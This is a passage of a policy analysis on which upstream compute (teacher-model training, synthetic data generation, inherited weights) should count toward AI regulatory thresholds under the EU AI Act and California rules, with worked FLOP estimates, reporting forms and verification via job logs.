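Casper, Bailey and Schreier also cite the European Commission as supporting the inclusion of teacher models. Their source is *Commission seeks input to clarify rules for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a press release of 22 April that opened the consultation on the draft guidelines. They were not referring to the final July guidelines, which exclude the training of teacher models.

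In its consultation document, the AI Office counted synthetic data generation and the training behind inherited weights, but did not mention distillation or teacher models. One could argue that a teacher's training also counts because it was "directly feeding into the training" of its student, the phrase the AI Office used for upstream work that counts. But that is an inference from a working document, and the Commission decided against this reading three months later.

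### A test based on reuse

The Commission's Joint Research Centre also commissioned a study, part of the *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, in which Erben, Negele, Heim and Sevilla propose a narrower rule. They count an operation if it directly updates the final model's parameters or produces training material that depends on the model's current state. They include the latter because such material would be of little use for training any other model.

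The main example is AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Searching through possible continuations before each move took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP. Training on the resulting move took about 10^11 FLOP, or 540 times less, so a standard that counted only parameter updates would miss nearly all the compute. The search counts because its results were valuable for correcting the program's play at that moment.

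Ordinary synthetic text fails the test because any developer could train on it, just as they could on a dataset written by people. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that recital 111 of the AI Act lists synthetic data generation among the activities whose compute should count. They would count the compute used to run a teacher model with fixed weights, but not the compute used to train it.

Their treatment of teachers is hard to reconcile with their test. A fixed teacher's probabilities for a fixed text don't depend on the student, so a developer can save them and train several students on them. This makes them about as reusable as synthetic text, so either both should count or neither should.

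When a developer builds a model from several trained ones, for example by turning them into a mixture of experts, Erben and colleagues recommend counting only the largest one's training compute by default. Ten models trained with 10^25 FLOP each would then contribute 10^25 FLOP to the combined model's total. The Frontier Model Forum would count all 10^26, provided the developer trained the combined model further. Erben and colleagues concede that a developer could hide compute by combining many models of similar size, but they had seen no evidence of this.

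The table compares the four methods. Casper, Bailey and Schreier's exemption for freely available resources applies to all the upstream steps.

| Method | Generating synthetic data | Training the teacher | Discarded experiments | Training behind inherited weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Frontier Model Forum | Unstated | Unstated | Not counted | Counted if the developer combines models and trains the result |
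| Epoch AI | Not counted | Not counted | Not counted | Counted |
| Casper, Bailey and Schreier | Counted | Counted | Counted | Counted |
| Erben and colleagues | Not counted if reusable | Not counted if the teacher is fixed | Not counted | Counted, but only once for a shared base |

### Whether a wider total predicts capability better

The argument for a wide count is that a threshold exists to find capable models, and upstream compute makes models capable. In their joint essay, Epoch AI and writers from Google DeepMind warn that regulators may be counting "a shrinking portion of what actually drives model capabilities". They give reward models as one example. OpenAI researchers partly credited a "universal verifier" for their gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, but a count limited to pre-training and post-training leaves out the compute used to build such a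 model.

However, the evidence that compute predicts capability comes largely from narrow totals. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) tested whether developers could get around a threshold by training a smaller model and letting it reason for longer. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence, hosted the project because its proposed treaty relies on training compute thresholds.

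Ruiloba Portilla compared benchmark scores, the number of tokens models used to answer, and their training compute. Models trained with more compute scored higher at any given number of tokens, and the benefit of extra tokens eventually ran out. To reach 70% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, models trained with about 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens. Models trained with about 10^25 needed 111,300, or 14 times fewer. (The analysis describes this gap as 1.4 orders of magnitude, which would be 25 times, but its own figures give about 1.2.)

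The training figures came from Epoch AI's database, so they left out synthetic data generation. A narrow count therefore still ranks models reasonably well, at least on the science and mathematics benchmarks that dominate the data. Developers rarely publish their upstream compute, so it is hard to repeat the comparison with wider totals. A wider count could plausibly predict capability better, but this is largely untested.

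### Operations of unequal value

A wide total also counts a FLOP of generation, a FLOP of pre-training and a FLOP of reinforcement learning equally, although they can have very different effects. The joint essay compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, a reasoning model probably built on it. The score on GPQA Diamond rose from 48% to 77%, and Epoch AI guesses that the additional training took less than 10% as much compute as pre-training. Spending the same compute on more pre-training would have barely changed the score.

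R1-Zero's large gain on the AIME mathematics exam is better documented, and the reinforcement learning that produced it used only a few per cent as much compute as pre-training the base model. Erben and colleagues would let providers leave techniques out of detailed tracking if those techniques together use less than 20% of total compute. R1-Zero's reinforcement learning would easily fall below that threshold, although under their proposal the regulator could still ask for it specifically.

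Teachers have the opposite problem, because their training can add a very large number that says little about the student. According to Epoch AI, about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1 into a smaller model. Generating them takes about

2 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (4 × 10^9) ≈ 3.0 × 10^20 FLOP,

while training R1 took roughly ten thousand times as much. DeepSeek's distilled student with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6% on AIME, and the one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%. Counting the generation would hardly change either student's total. Counting R1's training would add the same 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP or so to both, making a strong student and a weak one look more alike.

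Epoch AI tentatively estimates that training on a stronger model's output can reduce the compute needed by a factor of several, but probably less than ten for broad ability. A developer that used 3 × 10^24 FLOP might then get a model comparable to one trained with 10^25. This could be a better reason to set a lower threshold for distilled models, as Pistillo and Villalobos proposed, than to add all of the teacher's training compute to the student's total.

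In principle, a regulator could give each kind of compute its own weight:

weighted total = w₁ × pre-training + w₂ × reinforcement learning + w₃ × generation + …

According to the joint essay, nobody knows what the weights should be because the value of reasoning training may depend on the pre-trained model and the reward model. A weight that fits one project could therefore be badly wrong for another. Erben and colleagues similarly note that even if a developer could measure how much an auxiliary model's output improved its own model, there is no reliable way to convert that improvement into an amount of compute.

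### The synthetic-data loop

Ruiloba Portilla found it harder to dismiss the risk of a loop described by the philosopher Toby Ord. In this loop, a model uses a lot of compute to reason about problems, its developer trains a new model of similar size on the best answers, and the new model produces even better answers. AlphaGo Zero improved in a similar way.

Suppose a developer has a model like V3, with 37 billion active parameters and 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP of pre-training. The model generates 50 trillion tokens of reasoning, and the developer continues training it on the best 1% of those tokens.

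Generation: 2 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (5 × 10^13) = 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP

Training: 6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (5 × 10^11) = 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP

Under Epoch AI's convention, the total rises by about 3%. Counting generation as well more than doubles it, to 7.1 × 10^24 FLOP. If developers start to improve their models mainly in this way, a narrow count will miss most of the compute involved.

Even the EU's wider total omits some of the compute when a developer repeatedly uses one model to generate training data for the next. If the developer trains each new model from random weights, the earlier models are only teachers, and the Commission excludes their training. The only generated data that counts is the data for the latest model, so the total can drop at each round while the models keep improving. Casper, Bailey and Schreier would count every round.

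It isn't clear from public data whether any large developer runs such a loop, but Ruiloba Portilla shows that the conditions for one are in place. Developers are training smaller models on more text, which makes them cheaper to run, and the cost of reaching a given score on one widely used set of tests has fallen by a median factor of 73 per year. Some of that fall comes from cheaper chips and lower prices, which don't reduce the number of operations.

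### Double counting and outside checks

The case for a narrow count is mostly practical. A wide count is harder to estimate early and harder for outsiders to verify, which weakens Heim and Koessler's argument for using compute as a first filter. A developer can log how much text it generates, but it may not know before training how many experiments will fail, and it may be unable to inspect another company's teacher model.

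Counting the same operations toward several models matters little to a regulator checking one model at a time, but counting them twice toward one model, as in the V3 example, is an error. Developers can avoid this error by listing each training run and generation job once, although they need records of which earlier models contributed.

These considerations support counting private data generation more strongly than counting a teacher's training. A developer usually knows how much text it generated, and generation can use most of the compute, as it did for AlphaGo Zero. The case for counting failed experiments is weakest, because a developer can use what it learned from them in any number of later models. The main drawback of leaving out a teacher's training is that a developer could repeat the synthetic-data loop without increasing the total.

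### Capability tests and rules for companies

Several participants in this dispute want to rely less on total training compute. The Frontier Model Forum would prefer thresholds based more directly on capabilities. Until better measures exist, it would use compute as one of several triggers for testing. Heim and Koessler want regulators to update compute thresholds and combine them with other metrics.

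In *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, Microsoft asked for an optional alternative based on capabilities. It argued that there was no standard way to measure training compute and that a compute total could miss large gains from small amounts of training. Under its proposal, a company that modified a systemic-risk model could show that the new version scored no higher than the original on most relevant categories of benchmarks, instead of relying on how much compute the modification took.

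But Microsoft also accepted that benchmarks do not yet offer enough legal certainty to replace compute, because models quickly reach the highest possible scores and developers keep replacing the tests. Epoch AI warns that developers of distilled models may have optimised them for particular benchmarks, so a test could overstate the general ability of the models whose compute is hardest to count. A regulator also cannot test a model until it has been trained, whereas a provider can estimate its compute in advance.

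The joint essay also suggests the option of regulating organisations, partly because the exact definition of training compute would then matter less. If the same company trains a teacher, generates data with it and releases five students, a company-level rule could cover all of this without dividing the teacher's compute among the students. The rule would help less when the teacher belongs to another company, because the student's developer might be too small for the rule to cover even if its model was highly capable.

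## How far the boundary moves a reported figure, and what records support it

Compute thresholds require a single figure for each model, and that figure depends on what the developer includes. Suppose a company trains a dense 100-billion-parameter base model on 10 trillion tokens, then trains the same weights on another 5 trillion tokens and releases the result. Of those 5 trillion tokens, 3 trillion are private synthetic text. The company selected them from 6 trillion tokens generated by its unreleased teacher model. The teacher has 400 billion parameters, and the company trained it on 40 trillion tokens.

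Last stage: 6 × (1 × 10^11) × (5 × 10^12) = 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP

Base: 6 × (1 × 10^11) × (1 × 10^13) = 6.0 × 10^24 FLOP

Generation: 2 × (4 × 10^11) × (6 × 10^12) = 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP

Training the teacher: 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP

| Compute included | Running total, FLOP | Highest threshold passed | Rules that stop here |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Last stage | 3.0 × 10^24 | EU, 10^23 | None, if one company did all the training |
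| Also the base | 9.0 × 10^24 | EU, 10^23 | The EU's lower threshold; SB 53 on the narrow reading |
| Also generating the synthetic data | 1.38 × 10^25 | EU, 10^25 | The EU's higher threshold |
| Also training the teacher | 1.10 × 10^26 | California, 10^26 | The unenforced AI Diffusion rule |

The teacher's training makes up 87% of the widest total, which is about 37 times the narrowest. Adding the base checkpoint's compute changes no duties by itself, but it leaves the model 10% below the EU's higher threshold, so a moderately large upstream step, in this case generating the synthetic data, can decide the classification. Half of the generation compute went into text the company discarded, but even without that half the total would be 1.14 × 10^25 FLOP, which is over the threshold.

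The teacher's training compute is slightly below California's threshold. Counting all of it toward the student would make the student a frontier model, while the teacher, which is four times as large and probably more capable, would not be one.

The teacher is well over the EU's higher threshold. The company may have duties for it despite never releasing it, because the European Commission treats a model as placed on the market if a company uses it for "internal processes that are essential for providing a product or service". Generating a fifth of a commercial model's training text could arguably qualify. But the phrase more naturally describes a model that runs as part of a service, and the company had finished using the teacher before the product existed.

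### Changing one fact at a time

If the company publishes the 3 trillion synthetic tokens, the EU total falls to 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP, assuming that the exemption also covers the discarded text. To stay within the threshold, the company would have to publish nearly four-fifths of the tokens, because it can add at most 1.0 × 10^24 FLOP of generation, enough for about 0.6 trillion of the selected tokens.

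In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) give six months before work on a new model begins as an example cut-off for deciding whether a developer's own open releases count. Under that cut-off, publishing the corpus on the day of the model's release would not change the reported figure.

Now suppose another company owns the base and has published it. The modifier's 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP is more than a third of the base's 6.0 × 10^24, so the modifier becomes a provider. Its cumulative total should still be 1.38 × 10^25 under the rule on inherited weights.

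A slightly smaller modification gives a stranger result. If the modifier trains only on the 3 trillion synthetic tokens, it uses 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP, which is less than a third of the base's compute. It is not a provider under the indicative test, even though the finished model's cumulative compute is

6.0 × 10^24 + 1.8 × 10^24 + 4.8 × 10^24 = 1.26 × 10^25 FLOP.

The test uses only direct training compute here, so generation doesn't enter the comparison, although it took 80% as much compute as the base.

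If an estimate of 1.38 × 10^25 FLOP is accurate to within 30%, the true value is between 9.7 × 10^24 and 1.79 × 10^25, so the model might be just under the 10^25 threshold. The company should still notify the Commission, because its best estimate is above the threshold.

An error of that size would have to come mostly from the estimate of synthetic data compute, since the company knows its model's parameter count and how many tokens it trained on. If the training figure of 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP is right, the company would have to have overestimated generation compute nearly fivefold for the true total to be below 10^25.

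The margin cannot hide this model if the true total is 1.38 × 10^25. The lowest estimate that would be accurate to within 30% is

1.38 × 10^25 / 1.3 ≈ 1.06 × 10^25 FLOP,

which is still above the threshold. A provider can report less than 10^25 and stay within the margin only if the true total is less than 1.3 × 10^25.

Finally, suppose the company distils ten students from the same teacher and divides the teacher's training equally among them. Each student's share is 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP, and this model's widest total falls from 1.10 × 10^26 to 2.34 × 10^25. With only two students, the total would be 6.2 × 10^25, which is still under California's threshold. The EU total stays the same because it excludes the teacher's training.

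If all ten students also learned from the same corpus, and the guidelines allowed the company to divide the generation compute among them, this model's share would be 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP. Its EU total would then be 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP, below the threshold.

### The incentive to move spending

Publishing the corpus and training more students both lower a model's reported total without making the model less capable. A company that wants to stay under a threshold can look for changes like these or use less compute.

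For example, the company could generate its 6 trillion tokens with an 80-billion-parameter model instead of the 400-billion-parameter teacher. Generation would take 9.6 × 10^23 FLOP, and the EU total would be just under 10^25. The company would actually use less compute, and the text may be just as good if the task is only to rephrase web pages.

Alternatively, the company could move compute into a category the EU doesn't count. Suppose it trains the teacher for twice as long, using another 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP. The improved teacher writes 1.2 trillion tokens that are good enough to keep without filtering, and the company trains on them two and a half times. The EU total again falls to just under 10^25 FLOP, 28% less than before, while the compute the company actually used rises from 1.10 × 10^26 to about 2.0 × 10^26 FLOP.

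Excluding work from the compute count gives developers an incentive to shift compute to it when it can replace work that counts. Recomputing activations doesn't replace any counted work, so excluding it is harmless. Better teachers and reward models can partly replace longer training and larger synthetic datasets, so developers can more easily exploit their exclusion. Casper and colleagues warn that loose counting rules would strongly encourage such "creative compliance".

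The incentive has limits. On H100 chips running at half of peak speed and costing $2 per chip-hour, the extra teacher training would cost about $108 million, which is a lot to pay to avoid reporting and risk assessment. The strategy makes more sense for a company that needs a better teacher anyway. Developers whose models are far above the threshold gain nothing. DeepSeek-V3's narrow cost figure isn't evidence of evasion, because no regulator had asked for it.

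Some exclusions also have good reasons. Casper and colleagues would exempt work done only to reduce risks to society, such as training a model to refuse criminal requests, so that a threshold doesn't discourage it. The EU counts such training because it updates the model's parameters. The exemption would tempt developers to describe ordinary post-training as safety work, so Casper and colleagues would require a justification that outsiders can audit.

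They also recommend a separate threshold for cost. Generating text with a model takes a lot of compute. Paying people to write it takes none but costs much more, so a developer that switched between the two methods to stay below one threshold would move closer to the other threshold.

### Job logs and data records

The most basic evidence a reviewer needs to check a figure is the computing cluster's job logs, which record the chips each job used and how long it ran. The table converts the example into hours on an H100 chip, using the peak speed of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP/s in the EU guidelines. It assumes 50% utilisation for training and 20% for generation.

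| Work | FLOP | H100-hours |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both stages of the released model's training | 9.0 × 10^24 | 5.1 million |
| Generating the synthetic text | 4.8 × 10^24 | 6.7 million |
| Training the teacher | 9.6 × 10^25 | 54 million |

Generation takes more chip-hours than training the released model but only about half as many operations. A reviewer who applied the training utilisation to every job would put generation at 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP and the EU total at 2.1 × 10^25. Job logs therefore need accompanying utilisation measurements. In *Measuring Training Compute*, the Frontier Model Forum suggests that firms can use the hardware method for initial assessments, to narrow down which models need a more precise calculation.

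The *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* discusses verifying declared training runs by comparing measurement methods. Suppose the company declared only the last stage, 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP, but its logs showed 5.1 million H100-hours of training for the model. Together, these figures would imply that the chips ran at about 17% of peak speed, low enough for a reviewer to ask whether the company had left out the base checkpoint's compute.

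This comparison can't reveal a job that the company never disclosed. For such jobs, the collection discusses protecting whistleblowers and monitoring large clusters. Monitoring would help more with the teacher's training than with data generation, which can run on small clusters.

Job logs also don't record what happened to a job's output. The same 6.7 million hours could have produced training data or answers for customers. Data provenance records can show which, because they trace where each dataset came from and how the company processed it. In the example, they should connect the 6 trillion generated tokens to the 3 trillion that the company kept, and those 3 trillion to the training run that used them.

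Provenance records still have gaps when another company owns the generator or when the text comes unlabelled from the web. One reason Casper and colleagues give for leaving open models and datasets out of the count is that records of where these resources came from are inconsistent.

### Itemised compute reports

Casper and colleagues want developers to combine this evidence in an itemised report, much as companies do in financial accounting. The report would explain every estimate and exemption, and an auditor could check it. For the example, it might look like this:

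| Item | FLOP | Main evidence | Treatment in the EU total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base training | 6.0 × 10^24 | Model size, token count, job logs | Counted |
| Last stage | 3.0 × 10^24 | Model size, token count, job logs | Counted |
| Generating the selected text | 2.4 × 10^24 | Generator size, dataset records | Counted while the corpus is private |
| Generating the discarded text | 2.4 × 10^24 | Generation logs | Counted while the corpus is private |
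| Training the teacher | 9.6 × 10^25 | The teacher's own training records | Excluded |

The main advantage is that a reviewer can recalculate the total under a different rule. Nobody could work out California's narrow total from the figure of 1.38 × 10^25 alone, or tell whether the company had included the discarded text. Listing excluded items would also show regulators whether compute was moving into uncounted categories, which they would need to know before revising the rules.

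An itemised report can still omit a job, and an auditor would need the underlying logs to notice. The report would also reveal a lot about how a company builds its models, so developers would probably accept itemised reporting only if regulators kept the reports confidential. The EU's notification procedure doesn't require a separate figure for each step.

### The Model Documentation Form

The closest thing to a standard compute record in the EU is the *Model Documentation Form* in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code that providers can follow to show compliance. Providers complete the form and keep it up to date, but regulators see the part intended for them only on request.

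The AI Office can obtain the training compute to at least two significant figures, while national authorities can obtain only the order of magnitude. Both can see how the provider measured it. Providers also record energy use, the amount of training data, and the models and methods they used to generate synthetic data. In the example, the company would enter 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP and tick a box for synthetic data that is not publicly accessible.

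The form doesn't break compute down by activity, but a reviewer can roughly check the compute total against other entries. The provider must give the AI Office the training time in hardware-days, to at least one significant figure. If the company counted only the two training stages, it would write 2 × 10^5 H100-days. A total of 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP would then imply about 80% utilisation, or at least 65% allowing for rounding, well above the 50% that the Commission assumes. The reviewer could infer that the total included other work, probably data generation. If the company also counted the generation jobs, it would write 5 × 10^5 days, and the implied utilisation would be a more plausible 33%.

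The form is much less useful to a company that wants to modify someone else's model. It might need the original model's training compute for the one-third test, but downstream companies don't receive that figure through the form, only a range for the number of parameters, such as 100 to 500 billion. Unless they can learn more from the weights or the provider's publications, they may have to use the Commission's much stricter fallback limit.

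### The public summary of training content

Providers must also publish a summary of their training content, and the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out what it must cover. The summary is meant to help people such as copyright holders enforce their rights, so the template has no entry for compute.

The synthetic-data entry covers output from another model that the provider generated, or had someone else generate, to train its own model on directly, including through distillation. The provider must name any generating model that is on the market and describe others, including its own unreleased models. In the example, a reader of the summary would learn that a private teacher model existed and that the company used more than 10 trillion tokens of text in total. The company would not have to disclose that 3 trillion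 of those tokens were synthetic or that the teacher wrote 6 trillion.

The Commission left out the exact mix of data to protect trade secrets. It also excluded the use of AI to "clean or enrich data", such as captioning images, from the synthetic-data entry. A provider might argue that rephrasing web pages is enrichment, although the new model would still train directly on text that another model wrote.

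According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on the template, anyone who becomes a provider by modifying a model lists only the data used for the modification and names the original model. If another company owned the base in the example, the modifier would report 5 trillion tokens and so select a smaller size range, even though the finished model was trained on 15 trillion in total.

Published summaries vary in how much they reveal. The Swiss National AI Institute's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) covers Apertus 1.5, a family of open models, and gives the amount of text as 17 trillion tokens. If the 70-billion-parameter version trained on all of it once, that took about

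6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.7 × 10^13) = 7.1 × 10^24 FLOP.

Another 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP of private data generation would bring the model to the EU's higher threshold. The institute answers "Yes" to the question about synthetic data but doesn't name a generating model or give an amount. Much of the generation compute may be exempt, because the institute plans to release the datasets it republished for the model.

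OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes the model as neither a modification nor a fine-tune of a prior model. This suggests that there is no compute from a base checkpoint to add, but the model could still have learned from a teacher. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* says the company uses synthetic data to develop its systems, but this is too general to support a compute figure for any one model.

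Many summaries are also hard to find. The AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* lists 80 summaries that its researchers found and 46 models whose summaries they believe are mandatory but could not find. They grade summaries using the method in Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, which has 242 criteria, 28 of them for synthetic and other data. The Apertus 1.5 summary received a B+ for transparency and an A+ for usefulness, so even a highly rated summary may contain very little about data generation. The summary for Phi-4, whose developer relied unusually heavily on synthetic data, received a D for transparency and an F for usefulness.

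Orr (2026) argues in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* that disclosing a dataset's contents does not create accountability while the practices and reasoning behind the dataset stay hidden. For compute, the missing information includes how much text a developer rejected and why it left a step out of the reported total.

Martino Lena (2026) explains in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims* that since August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand unpublished documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures. It could therefore request job logs and dataset records to check a compute total near the threshold. Its first requests concerned cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

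### Designation on capability

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on the guidelines, the Commission can designate a model below the compute threshold if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. It can do so on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientific experts, so it can regulate a model without winning a dispute over FLOP. Training compute is still one of the criteria, along with others such as the number of parameters and the size of the dataset, according to Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General Purpose AI Obligations*.

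The Commission's power to designate models reduces the benefit of moving compute into uncounted categories. Even if the company in the example publishes its corpus and reports 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP, the Commission can still designate a model that performs as well as the leading ones. A total just below the threshold is not enough for designation, though. The Commission expects the level that counts as most advanced to rise over time, so a model of this size might not reach it.

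When a provider's duties begin depends on why the Commission acts. If it designates a model for its capabilities, the duties begin when it informs the provider of the decision, so a provider that moves compute into a legitimate exclusion can gain some time. If the company had kept its corpus private, left out the generation compute and failed to notify, its duties would date from when the model met the condition for systemic risk. Hiding the counted compute would therefore gain it no time, and the Commission could fine it.

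The provider can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation after six months, but must give new reasons why the model no longer presents systemic risks. A lower FLOP total would be a weak reason if the Commission had based its decision on the model's performance.
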